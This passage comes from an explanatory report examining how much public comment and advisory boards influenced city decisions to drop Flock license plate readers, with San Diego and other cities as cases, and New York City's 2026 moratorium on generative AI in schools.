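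Opponents now had five of the nine votes, one short of the six needed to override a veto by Mayor Todd Gloria, who wanted to keep the cameras. After the committee vote, he said leaders should not make "life easier for criminals".

On November 12, news broke that police had allegedly used the Flock system in an internal investigation to track an officer and a civilian with whom he was allegedly involved. Raul Campillo, until then a firm supporter, withdrew his support and asked for an audit, which gave opponents their sixth vote. The next day, the mayor said he would not veto ending the program. Council President Joe LaCava moved the annual review forward from December. On November 16, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of the plate readers, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS story.

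The San Diego City Council also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorization for the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators handling the shutdown had lost access. San Diego appears to be the largest U.S. city to shut off a network of fixed license plate readers.

Scored step by step, the story looks like this:

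| When | What the board or public wanted | What officials did | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Speakers and privacy groups objected to police use of the streetlight cameras | The mayor turned them off and the council backed an ordinance | Reversal of an existing use |
| July 2022 | Most speakers opposed the amendments to the ordinance | The council passed the amended version | No effect |
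| 2023 | The board advised rejecting the plate readers as written | The council approved them, 6–3 | No effect on the approval |
| November 12, 2025 | The board advised stopping until police made four changes | A committee voted 4–0 to reauthorize | No effect |
| December 9, 2025 | The same advice, and hours of mostly hostile testimony | The council approved, 5–3, and police accepted or agreed to consider most recommendations | Conditions attached |
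| April to June 2026 | The board rejected the plate readers again | A council majority continued the contract | No effect |
| November 16, 2026 | Opponents wanted the cameras off | The council ended the use, 7–0 | Reversal of an existing use |

### How much credit does the board deserve?

The board had recommended stopping a year before the council did, but the members who changed position gave reasons other than its advice in their public statements. Whitburn and Lee talked mainly about residents' fears, and Campillo about police misuse. The mood had also changed nationally. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an investigation of officers around the country who had misused plate readers to track people, and several other cities had already dropped Flock. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) likewise connects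 the members' changes of position to growing concern about privacy and police abuse.

The misuse story probably determined the timing. Without it, opponents would have had five votes and faced a possible mayoral veto, and the cameras might well have stayed another year. Opponents had those five votes because of fears about immigration enforcement.

The board's four conditions would probably not have prevented the scandal, because they were mostly about Flock and the alleged misuse came from inside the police department. The board did see this risk, and its March 2026 guide suggests that departments require a valid case number before a search and have someone independent check the records. But an internal investigation might have had a case number, and the search would then have met that requirement.

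The ordinance mattered more than the board. It put the plate readers on the council's agenda every year, so when members changed their minds, they could move up a vote that was already due. A sympathetic member could have forced a vote without it, as Henry Foster III did in October when he brought the proposal to the budget committee he chairs. But the annual review made the vote routine, and it let the council withdraw an authorization instead of having to find grounds to break a five-year contract.

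The TRUST SD Coalition may deserve the most credit, since it helped bring about the ordinance and then used it for years. The board helped by giving the coalition regular meetings to speak at and official memos to quote. How much this helped is hard to measure, because the coalition would have campaigned without a board, as it did in 2020.

### Boards in other cities

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission is older than San Diego's board and has the same limits. It declined to back a new Flock contract in the fall of 2025. In November, a nonprofit led by Brian Hofer, who had chaired the commission for years, sued the city over outside agencies' searches of its plate data. The council approved the contract 7–1 in December, with "significant contractual amendments", according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). On the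 scale, this approval with conditions is the same result as San Diego's a week earlier. It is hard to say whether the amendments came from the commission's opposition, the lawsuit or public pressure, since all three favored limits on the contract.

Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group writes a civil liberties assessment that becomes part of the city's impact report, and the city's chief technology officer must respond to it in writing. San Diego's board is not guaranteed a reply. In 2024, the Seattle group objected to a police plan for street cameras and a center to monitor them, but the council approved the plan.

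Berkeley's board shows that a few volunteers can find problems in a contract if they get to read it. Police there wanted to add fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones to the Flock platform that already ran their plate readers. The board received the master contract less than 27 hours before its meeting on March 11, 2026. A week later, it asked the council in a letter to delay the vote and require nine changes.

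The letter identified terms that the police department's reports to the council had not disclosed. Flock could upgrade the platform without the city's consent, keep using anonymized data forever, and transfer the contract to a buyer of the company. The contract capped Flock's total liability at about a year's fees, or $65,000 to $80,000 per program. The city could leave early only if Flock committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days, or went out of business. Few people could explain a liability cap and propose a replacement in a two-minute public comment. The letter is strong evidence that boards can supply new information, which is one way testimony might influence a vote. But the short notice also shows how easily staff can leave a board too little time to do so.

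New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force could hardly recommend changing or stopping particular systems, because it had not been able to examine them. In 2017, a council member proposed making city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. The council instead created a task force of officials and outside experts to recommend rules, and it worked from 2018 to 2019. In April 2019, two of its members, the researchers Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained to the council that the city had not given the group the information it needed about the systems agencies used. The task force's final report that November offered general recommendations, and the mayor created a post to oversee the city's algorithms.

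Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check, an algorithm meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation for errors or fraud. The council, whose 15 members include people who receive welfare benefits, opposed it, but the city ran a live pilot in 2023 anyway. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city had adjusted the model after early tests showed bias against people with a migration background, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city dropped the algorithm because its results were still biased.

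As in San Diego, the tool went ahead despite the objection and ended only after evidence showed it had failed. But Amsterdam's officials had committed to testing for bias before full use, so the evidence came from a planned trial rather than a scandal.

### How often do councils follow their boards?

No published study appears to count how often advisory boards change what agencies do. Counting how often boards and councils agree would be misleading. In April 2026, San Diego's board accepted 53 of 54 police technologies. If the council had then kept all 54, the two would have agreed on 98% of them. But the police wanted to keep those 53 anyway, so the board's approval probably changed little.

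The six cases here where a board and an agency disagreed are more informative. Three are from San Diego, and one each is from Oakland, Seattle and Amsterdam. Officials went ahead at the next decision in all six, though they changed the terms in at least two, Oakland and San Diego in December 2025.

Six well-known disputes are a biased sample, and they leave out any proposal that police dropped because they expected the board to object. The count also depends on when it is taken. San Diego's council rejected the board's advice within five weeks in 2025, but did what the board had asked within about a year.

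## What made cities drop license plate readers?

Many other local governments had already dropped license plate readers when San Diego voted. Between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026, 284 did so, according to a database from the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing over the cameras in two cities. Residents had objected in many of these places, but their objections alone rarely explain why officials acted when they did. Councils often acted after someone showed that outside agencies had searched the city's data or that officers had misused it. Public comment seems to have mattered most when officials then had to choose between tightening the rules and ending the contract.

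### What Flock's cameras do

Nearly all of the canceled contracts were with Flock Safety. Besides reading plates, its cameras use AI to record each vehicle's make, model, color, roof racks, decals and dents, according to KQED's *As Federal Surveillance Grows, Santa Cruz Axes Powerful License Plate Readers*. Police in Alder Creek could therefore search for a green pickup with a ladder rack and a dented door without knowing its plate number. A surveillance expert quoted by TechSpot (2026) says Flock's system also allows searches by keyword and for people.

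Most of the controversy concerns the network that connects the cameras. If Alder Creek shares its data, an officer in another state can search it, usually without a warrant. Flock says each customer decides whom to share with, but many officials later learned that they had been sharing more widely than they thought, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). AI itself is less often the main complaint. One exception is Avon, Colorado, where the council canceled by 4 votes to 3 after residents raised concerns about data security and the use of AI.

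### How many cities quit, and out of how many?

Most of the groups that count cancellations also campaign on privacy, and each has its own rules for counting. Secure Justice, a nonprofit led by Brian Hofer, the former chair of Oakland's privacy commission, publishes the *Flock Termination Tracker*. Common Dreams reports an earlier count by the Ban Flock Cameras project, and *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) gives one from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

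| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Flock Cameras | Terminated Flock contracts | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82, of which 39 in 2026 |
| ACLU | Localities that ended Flock contracts | The year to July 2026 | More than 55 |
| Secure Justice | Terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals by cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions | 2021 to August 2026 | 214, of which 165 in 2026 |
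| Institute for Justice | Cancellations and nonrenewals with any camera company, but no pauses or changes of vendor | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284, of which 263 in 2026 |

The counts differ mainly because of the dates they cover and whether they include pauses. For January through August 2026, the Institute for Justice's entries total 144, below Secure Justice's 165, as expected given the institute's stricter rules. For August alone, the two nearly agree, at 86 and about 90. Both groups probably rely on many of the same news reports, so this is not independent confirmation, but the August surge is unlikely to be just a result of one group's method. The Institute for Justice lists 89 more cancellations in September and 30 in the first three weeks of October. That looks like a slowdown, although late entries may still raise the October figure. Its list has small errors, such as two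 entries for Newport, Kentucky.

The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) found only about 23 city council votes against the cameras in 2026. It appeared before most of the surge, but counting only council votes would have produced a lower number than the Institute for Justice's 284 cases anyway. In about 90 of those cases, a sheriff, police chief or mayor ended the program and the entry mentions no vote. These officials could drop the cameras without waiting for a council meeting, just as Denver's mayor could keep them against the council's wishes.

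Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products. Secure Justice counted 165 cancellations, about 3% of that total, and the Institute for Justice counted 263, about 5%. A Flock spokesperson told reporters that new city partnerships in 2026 had outpaced nonrenewals by about 10 to 1, but the company did not disclose the number of nonrenewals. If it were 165, Flock would have signed 1,650 new cities in eight months, equal to a third of its customer base. But "nonrenewals" may leave out contracts that cities ended early, which make up most of the Institute for Justice's list. If Flock counted only 50 nonrenewals, the same ratio would mean 500 new cities.

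That statement also came before the September cancellations. In December, Flock announced it was cutting 28% of its staff, nearly 400 jobs, after growing more slowly than it had expected (ABC News, *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, 2026). Its founders called the past year their "most challenging" (Gibbs, *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash*, 2026). So Flock may well have gained more cities than it lost and still have suffered badly from the backlash.

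The 3% and 5% figures don't measure how often opponents win, because most of the 5,000 communities may never have had a dispute. If residents organized against the cameras in 500 of them, 263 cancellations would mean that opponents won about half the time. If residents organized in 1,500, the rate would be about 18%. Nobody seems to have counted the disputes, and some cancellations happened without one.

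Renewals are much harder to find than cancellations. Advocacy groups don't keep lists of renewals, and a council may renew the cameras in the same vote as a dozen other contracts. On August 17, 2026, at the height of the backlash, the council in Jefferson City, Missouri, renewed its agreement for 21 cameras with one member dissenting (Kaminski, 2026, *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*). In a quieter year, that vote might not have made the news. Anyone who judges public influence from press reports will therefore overestimate how often residents contest the cameras and how often they win.

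### Six cities that faced opposition

The fairest comparison is between cities where opponents were active and officials still reached different decisions.

| City | What officials heard | What preceded the vote | Vote | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santa Cruz, California, January 2026 | Over an hour of comment, all against Flock except for a police union speaker | Audits of outside searches, and a recommendation from three council members | 6–1 to terminate | Contract ended early |
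| Mountain View, California, February 2026 | "Significant feedback", according to the mayor | A police audit, after which the chief switched off the cameras | Unanimous to terminate | Contract ended |
| San Jose, California, March 2026 | A large protest outside and speakers on both sides | The police chief proposed tighter rules | Unanimous to revise the program | 500 cameras stay, and data lasts 30 days instead of a year |
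| Cleveland, Ohio, July 2026 | An organized campaign against, with police and a clergy group in favor | The contract was expiring, and a committee had voted no | 9–6 to extend | Six more months, with limits on data sharing |
| Pflugerville, Texas, August 2026 | A resident's findings from public records | The city manager had ordered staff to cover the cameras | Unanimous to cancel | Contract ended |
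| Columbia, Missouri, November 2026 | Dozens of residents against renewal | The contract was due to end in March 2027 | 5–2 against renewal | Contract will lapse |

Columbia is a useful case because its council has faced similar crowds three times. In 2022, it voted 4–3 to reject a different police surveillance product after almost four hours of comment and discussion (KBIA, 2022). In October 2024, residents again turned out in large numbers to oppose surveillance, but the council voted 5–2 to buy the Flock cameras (KBIA, *Columbia City Council ups surveillance to assist law enforcement*, 2024). The city had held eight public input meetings before that vote (City of Columbia, *Flock Safety Cameras*). Two years later, after dozens of people at a hearing urged it to leave Flock, the council voted 5–2 not to renew its contract (Matos, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock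 Safety*, 2026).

A crowd alone therefore can't decide the matter. In 2024, the police chief, the county prosecutor, the chamber of commerce and a realtors' group all supported the purchase, according to Hauswirth in *Columbia’s city council approves Flock cameras*. The council's membership changed between the votes, and by 2026 the opponents had two years of news about how other cities' data had been used. A week after the vote, the council asked for alternatives to Flock, so its members may have objected more to the company than to the cameras.

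In Santa Cruz, the final meeting probably changed little. The week before, three council members had recommended ending the contract, and Mayor Fred Keeley had voted against the original one, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. That made four likely votes on a seven-member council before anyone spoke. Councilmember Sonja Brunner proposed keeping the cameras but sharing data only with nearby agencies, and nobody seconded the motion. Mountain View's cameras had been off for three weeks when its council voted, and Pflugerville's were already covered. Residents in all three cities got what they asked for, but officials had largely made up their minds before the votes.

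Cleveland was much more divided, and it ultimately extended its Flock contract. In June, three of the four committee members present voted against a one-year extension, even though police said losing the system would be "crippling" to investigations, according to Axios' *Council committee declines to renew Flock contract* (2026). In July, the committee approved an extension 5–2 after cutting the term to six months and adding limits on data sharing. The full council then approved it, with East Side members mostly in favor and West Side members mostly against, WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026) reports. Michael Polensek, an East Side member, said he never wanted to tell a bereaved family that police couldn't trace a killer. Tanmay Shah, a West Side member, rejected the idea that protecting immigrants had to come at the expense of Black residents.

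The Cleveland result belongs under "conditions attached". Its ordinance requires a warrant before any outside agency can get the data, but the city had already blocked their access, so part of this condition put an existing practice into law. The contract's shorter term may matter more, because the contract returns to the council within months.

### What audits and records requests revealed

In Pflugerville, an Austin suburb, resident Sam Aly used the state's public records law to ask who had searched the city's cameras. Between February 16 and August 15, 2026, Pflugerville police ran 5,078 searches and 459 outside agencies ran 1,597,918, according to Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026). That is about 315 outside searches for every local one. City officials had assured residents that nationwide sharing was off.

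Most of the 1.6 million searches probably had nothing to do with Pflugerville, because one search of a shared network can cover the cameras of every city in it. But the city's own records showed that officials had told residents something untrue, which is much harder to dismiss than a general fear of surveillance.

Mountain View police discovered, without a resident's request, that a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since the city installed them. More than 250 California agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorized searches, according to the City of Berkeley (2026), whose police oversight board used the case as a warning. In Santa Cruz, the residents' group Get the Flock Out reported that state agencies had searched the city's cameras roughly 4,000 times for federal law enforcement in about five months.

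These cases support the view that testimony works by supplying new information. The most useful information came from people who spent weeks studying logs and records, and public comment was only one place to present it. Councilmember Shebreh Kalantari-Johnson, who had earlier voted for the Santa Cruz contract, said new information about the company and the political climate had made her reconsider. Opponents would probably have had less effect on her if they had only repeated their 2024 arguments.

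Audits also explain why some places with little public opposition dropped their license plate readers. In Wisconsin, Winnebago County's sheriff and four nearby police departments jointly announced that they were dropping theirs after learning that their data had gone out of state. The Institute for Justice's summary of the announcement doesn't cite public opposition or a hearing as a reason.

### Immigration enforcement and police misuse

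Immigration enforcement seems to explain the first part of the wave better than the second. Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, at least 30 localities deactivated their cameras or canceled contracts, including the liberal college towns of Flagstaff, Cambridge, Eugene and Santa Cruz. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied having federal contracts, but the company later admitted to trial programs with two federal agencies. Santa Cruz councilmember Susie O'Hara said that a fatal shooting by an immigration agent in Minneapolis, six days before her council's vote, helped convince her to leave the system entirely.

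By August, the opposition had spread well beyond such towns. Two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their contracts on the same day (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). Bolivar, Missouri, voted unanimously to cancel and to ban plate readers. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, cited the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. Fear of deportations is unlikely to be the main reason in all of these places.

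People can object to misuse by individual officers whatever they think about immigration. In August, the Institute for Justice published a separate database of over 100 cases of police using plate readers for romantic stalking, according to Common Dreams. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges. These stories came out around the same time as the surge, and some officials cited them. Stow, Massachusetts, canceled after officers misused the system, and Chesterton, Indiana, canceled after the town appointed a special prosecutor to investigate a former officer.

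But the same news reached cities that kept their cameras. Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract even though the department had reprimanded an officer for five months of "personal use" of the database. Misuse makes the cameras harder to defend, but a council can respond by disciplining the officer and tightening the rules.

### Where comment seems to have made the difference

The clearest case of public opposition leading a city to drop the cameras is Flagstaff, Arizona, where the council voted in December 2025 to end its contract with Flock. The police had already left Flock's national and statewide search networks, limited sharing to two local agencies and cut data storage from 30 days to 14, but residents at the meeting were still overwhelmingly critical. Mayor Becky Daggett told NPR that she had at first hoped to keep the cameras with more safeguards, but came to see that the community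 had lost trust in Flock.

Flagstaff's safeguards had dealt with much of the problem that audits revealed elsewhere, so the council could have defended keeping its cameras. San Jose's council did keep its cameras three months later, when it tightened its own rules. Public opposition, at the meeting and before it, best explains why Flagstaff dropped them instead. The mayor gave her account after the vote and may have given residents too much credit, but she had little reason to make up that she had earlier hoped to keep the cameras.

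In Oxford, Ohio, the police review commission recommended keeping the license plate reader contract with new safeguards, including cutting the 2,215 departments that could see the city's data down to those in surrounding counties. The council instead voted 6–1 to end the contract, heeding the residents who had spoken against it, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026).

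The city council in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, approved a contract in April 2026 and unanimously rescinded it one day later. The price and the product almost certainly hadn't changed, so unless members learned something new in between, they most likely reversed the decision because of the reaction to the first vote.

About 90 of the Institute for Justice's 284 entries, roughly a third, list residents' objections as a reason. Davidson County, North Carolina, ended its contract after 14 people spoke against it at a hearing, and Wylie, Texas, did so after a petition from 700 residents. The one-third share probably understates how often residents complained, because each entry gives only a line or two of explanation. It could also overstate how often complaints decided the matter, because officials like to say they listened. Mountain View's mayor, Emily Ramos, credited residents' feedback in the city's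 announcement, but when she explained the decision to Lee, she stressed that Flock had broken the terms of the agreement.

Other places gave reasons that had little to do with public input. Maries County, Missouri, quit after Flock's representatives missed a meeting with county officials. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half the county's cameras. Salida, Colorado, canceled for lack of results.

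### The governors of Texas and Florida

On August 28, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott blocked state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. On August 31, Florida's transportation department barred plate readers from state highways, a few days after Governor Ron DeSantis called them a violation of privacy. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) describes both actions and the cancellations that followed, including El Paso's.

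The governors could not have caused the August surge, because most of it happened before they acted. They did have a visible effect in September, when at least 23 of the 89 cancellations on the Institute for Justice's list were in Texas or Florida. As many as 66 were in other states, where neither governor had any authority.

Only 11 entries on the list, from August through September, cite a state action as the reason. Local comment probably added very little in these cases. Stephens County, Texas, dropped its plan when the state money stopped, and several Florida counties quit after the state revoked their permits for roadside cameras. Elsewhere in Texas and Florida, residents and governors were pushing for the same outcome. Palm Bay, Florida, cut its funding after what the Institute for Justice calls a fierce backlash from residents. El Paso's council shut down 150 cameras and went beyond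 the governor's order by requiring its own approval for any future ones.

The governors may have been responding to the same opposition as the councils. Texas already had an organized movement against the cameras, and Abbott acted just before the Texas Tribune reported that a state agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on them. But Abbott's press secretary cited criminal cases against police as the reason for the crackdown. Local comment may have helped make the cameras a state issue, but there is no good way to separate its effect from that of the press.

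### Did cities copy each other?

A cancellation in one city makes the next one easier. Officials can see that a neighbor left without disaster, and opponents can cite it in public comment. Springfield, Oregon, canceled after the revelations in neighboring Eugene. San Marcos, Texas, let its contract lapse soon after the surrounding county canceled, according to the San Marcos Record's *City declines Flock Safety renewal*. The council's vote to renew was tied, so the contract ended.

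Cities also have a reason to follow each other out of Flock's network, because it becomes less useful as members leave. If 100 cities share data, 4,950 pairs of cities can search each other's cameras. If 5 leave, 4,465 pairs remain, so losing 5% of the members removes about 10% of the connections. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced in October that the city would not renew because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Public testimony in one city can therefore make the cameras less useful in another.

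The 90 cancellations in August can't be treated as independent tests of whether public comment works, because many of these councils were reacting to the same news and to each other. Some of the speakers were also part of a wider campaign. In Harrisonburg, Virginia, the council canceled unanimously after hearing from members of DeFlock Harrisonburg, which shares the DeFlock name with a national project that maps the cameras. In St. Paul, Minnesota, several dozen people from the city and elsewhere in the Twin Cities spoke at a special meeting, and the mayor announced the removal of the city's two cameras the same day, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026). National campaigns still need local people to speak at each meeting, but a council can't assume that the number of speakers reflects local opinion. In League City's referendum, 54%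 rejected the cameras, which suggests that a majority opposed them in at least one place, though by a much narrower margin than the mood at many hearings would suggest.

### The police case for the cameras

Police can point to cases where plate readers helped. Oklahoma City's chief, Ron Bacy, told the council that the technology had helped recover 1,280 vehicles, find 210 missing people and investigate 60 murders, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback* (2026). One man at the meeting described how cameras had helped recover his stolen car. Plate readers also helped police find the body of the suspect in the December 2025 Brown University shooting. Even some cities that ended their contracts agree that the cameras are useful. When Tempe, Arizona, announced that it was ending its contract, it said the cameras had helped its police, according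 to Stieber's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026).

Such counts show that police used the cameras in a case, but not whether they would have solved it without them. Officers might have found some of the 1,280 vehicles abandoned on a street a few days later anyway. The counts also leave out errors. An inspector general's audit in Los Angeles found that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Local results also vary. The sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, cited a low recovery rate for stolen vehicles when he dropped the cameras, and the police chief in Adrian, Michigan, thought the city would benefit from spending the money elsewhere.

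The cancellations make a better test possible. Researchers could compare stolen-car recoveries and solved violent crimes in the 175 or so places that quit in August and September 2026 with those in similar places that kept their cameras, before and after the change. They would have to allow for the fact that places where the cameras had done little were probably quicker to drop them, and leave out cities where another agency's cameras kept running. Until someone does this, councils have to weigh the chief's list of solved cases against the residents' list of abuses, with no good estimate of how many of either would have happened without the cameras.

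## Did school board testimony change how schools use AI?

School AI tools are newer than license plate readers, and in early 2026 many officials were undecided about them. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, is the clearest case of public opposition changing a school AI policy. In March 2026, the city published draft guidance that mostly left students' use of AI to their teachers' judgment. In September, under the same mayor and schools chancellor, it banned generative AI, such as chatbots, for nearly 600,000 students. But testimony at school board meetings was only part of the opposition, and the board never voted on the ban.

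### A board that can refuse contracts

New York's school board, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on contracts and on opening and closing schools. The mayor appoints most of its members and the chancellor, who runs the schools. People long regarded the panel as a rubber stamp. A 2022 change in state law gave members one-year terms and stopped mayors from removing appointees who defied them, according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Advisory Panel Exerts Influence Over School Closures*. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, therefore spent six months with members his predecessor, Eric Adams, had chosen.

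AI contracts had met opposition before Mamdani arrived. In December 2024, officials withdrew a $1.9 million contract for an AI reading tutor hours before the panel's vote, a day after the city comptroller objected, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024). In October 2025, the panel did not approve three AI contracts, including one for Amira, a reading tutor that collects recordings of children's voices. In *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night* (2025), Leonie Haimson thanked the parents, teacher and student who had spoken against them. Haimson co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and campaigns against these products, so this is a participant's account. Vendors can try again after losing, so opponents have to defeat them each time. Three of the vendors were back on the agenda two months later, according to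 NYC Public School Parents (2025).

The refusals also achieved less than they seemed to. Haimson (*Why we need a moratorium on use of AI*, 2026) counted four by April and complained that the Education Department let schools use the products anyway. The complaint seems largely fair. Schools make most software purchases themselves, and the department doesn't always track them, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026). At a council hearing in June, officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products, or which ones.

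The panel can block a particular purchase, but the product can still reach children by another route. The panel declined to approve a contract for the tutor Amira. Ten months later, in September 2026, City Hall announced that it would switch off AI features in existing products, and a mayoral adviser listed Amira among them. Amira may have reached schools through HMH, a curriculum publisher that partners with it.

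### The draft guidance and the AI high school

On March 24, 2026, New York City released its guidance on AI in schools and gave the public 45 days to comment. The guidance used a "traffic light" to rate the risk of different uses. It let teachers use AI for brainstorming and scheduling but prohibited it for grading and counseling (New York City Public Schools, 2026). It included little about students and rated their use of AI yellow.

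The Coalition for an AI Moratorium, a group of parents, educators and advocates, wanted a two-year halt instead. On April 16, it rallied outside City Hall and gave the mayor's senior education adviser a petition with nearly 2,000 signatures. A member of its steering committee said that Mamdani controlled the schools and could simply slow the process down, according to Touré (2026), in *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*.

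The opponents' first big success was against the city's plan to open Next Generation Technology High School, where AI would play a central role, in Manhattan that fall. Chancellor Kamar Samuels withdrew the plan on April 27, two days before the panel was due to vote on it. Panel chair Gregory Faulkner did not believe a single member would have voted for it, and said only a handful of the comments he received from parents were supportive, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026).

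But AI was only one of the objections. The school would have selected students by their academic records, and Faulkner said he would have voted no for that reason alone. Samuels also withdrew three plans, unrelated to AI, to close or move schools on the Upper West Side. At the time, Mamdani was asking state lawmakers for four more years of mayoral control, and Chalkbeat (2026) noted that losing a prominent vote would have made it harder for him to argue that he listened to families.

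Samuels denied that he withdrew the plans because he expected to lose the vote. Panel member Naveed Hasan, who represents Manhattan parents, was skeptical and told a reporter that the department doesn't generally leave items on the agenda when it lacks the votes. If Hasan is right, parents' objections mattered because the school could not open without the panel's approval. If the plan had not needed a vote, the same objections might have produced only a reply.

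### Seven hours of testimony

More than 100 people testified at the panel's meeting on April 29, which lasted nearly seven hours. Most opposed any AI in classrooms, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. By then the high school was off the agenda, and most of the testimony was about the guidance, which the panel was not voting on that night.

The panel did vote on 30 contracts, three of them for educational technology. It rejected one, with Age of Learning, whose software teaches children from preschool through second grade. It approved the other two, including a $500,000 contract with the test preparation company Kaplan. Kaplan had recently added AI features to some products, and several speakers had brought up a breach that exposed the personal information of 1.4 million people.

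*Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), an account by the advocates NYC Public School Parents, suggests that parents' comments helped defeat Age of Learning's contract, even though three company representatives spoke for it. But the panel approved two other contracts after hearing the same crowd, so the size of the crowd can't explain why it rejected this one, though the children's ages may. The rejected contract supposedly contained no AI products, only an optional feature that could use AI to make recommendations. The panel had also rejected AI contracts the previous fall and might have rejected this one without the crowd.

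At least one member had changed his position. Hasan had supported the AI high school but announced at the meeting that he now favored a two-year moratorium. Faulkner was concerned about a moratorium, but said the panel had received no briefings on AI research and that he didn't know enough about the technology. Testimony is most likely to sway undecided officials like him.

### From "missed the mark" to a moratorium

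The city had received more than 6,000 comments on its guidance by the May 8 deadline. On May 26, Samuels told an audience, "We missed the mark." He said he had first thought families were afraid of AI, but their feedback showed him that they were angry and distrusted the school system and the companies selling to it, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026).

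Officials rarely say so directly what they learned from public input. Samuels learned how many people objected and how strongly, which fits the view of testimony as a political signal better than the view that it supplies new facts. Still, his plans were fairly modest at that point. He said the department was looking closely at restrictions for the youngest students, particularly those aged three to five.

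Twenty-nine of the City Council's 51 members asked the mayor on June 10 to pause AI in schools, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). The council doesn't run the schools, but its members represent the same parents. They wrote that the guidance reflected too little input from parents and teachers and did not address student privacy. In July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the final policy was ready.

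In late August, the panel rejected a $1.65 million extension of a contract with the software company Oracle. Mamdani had appointed most of the members a month earlier. Officials said the contract included no AI tools, but members' doubts about privacy and AI spending prevailed, according to Chalkbeat. The vote was 9 to 6 in favor, with 2 abstentions, but contracts need 13 yes votes to pass, however many members take part.

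The opponents' victory lasted about five weeks. On September 30, the panel approved the extension by 16 votes to 4, again with 2 abstentions (Zimmerman, 2026, *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*). Officials had warned that losing Oracle could disrupt a help center for more than 150,000 employees and another that takes about 1,000 enrollment calls a day. Some members voted yes reluctantly. Higher attendance probably helped too, since five more members took part than in August. The reversal suggests that a panel can refuse a new product fairly easily but will struggle to refuse one that schools already depend on.

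Mamdani and Samuels announced the moratorium on September 2, between the two Oracle votes. It bars students in eighth grade and below, including those in the city's program for two-year-olds, from using generative AI during the 2026–27 school year. The ban covers two-thirds of the city's students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students may use five approved tools in supervised pilots. Students with disabilities and multilingual learners can get exceptions, and teachers may still plan lessons with AI.

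The city also said it would disable AI in 38 products that schools were already using. It did not name them at first, and it was unclear how officials would enforce the rules, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). In October, Chalkbeat published the list in *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list included a chatbot that the Education Department had built. Some of the companies said their products did not belong on it.

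On the scale of outcomes, the moratorium counts as a delay for tools that schools had not yet adopted and as a reversal for the 38 products already in use. The coalition had asked for a two-year moratorium covering every grade, but got a one-year moratorium covering two-thirds of students.

### What moved City Hall?

Comparing the March draft with the September policy is a good way to look for public influence, because the same mayor and chancellor were in office for both. Their position changed within five months, and there are several possible causes.

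Mamdani's own views can't fully explain the change. In the summer of 2025, he told business leaders that AI could help with lesson plans, then said it should supplement teachers, not replace them. In a survey for a parents' political group, he accused Adams of a "cavalier approach" to AI in schools and promised guardrails before any expansion. He was easier to persuade than an enthusiast would have been, but parents still criticized his administration's March draft for doing too little to curb AI. If his own views had been enough, the first draft would probably have been stricter.

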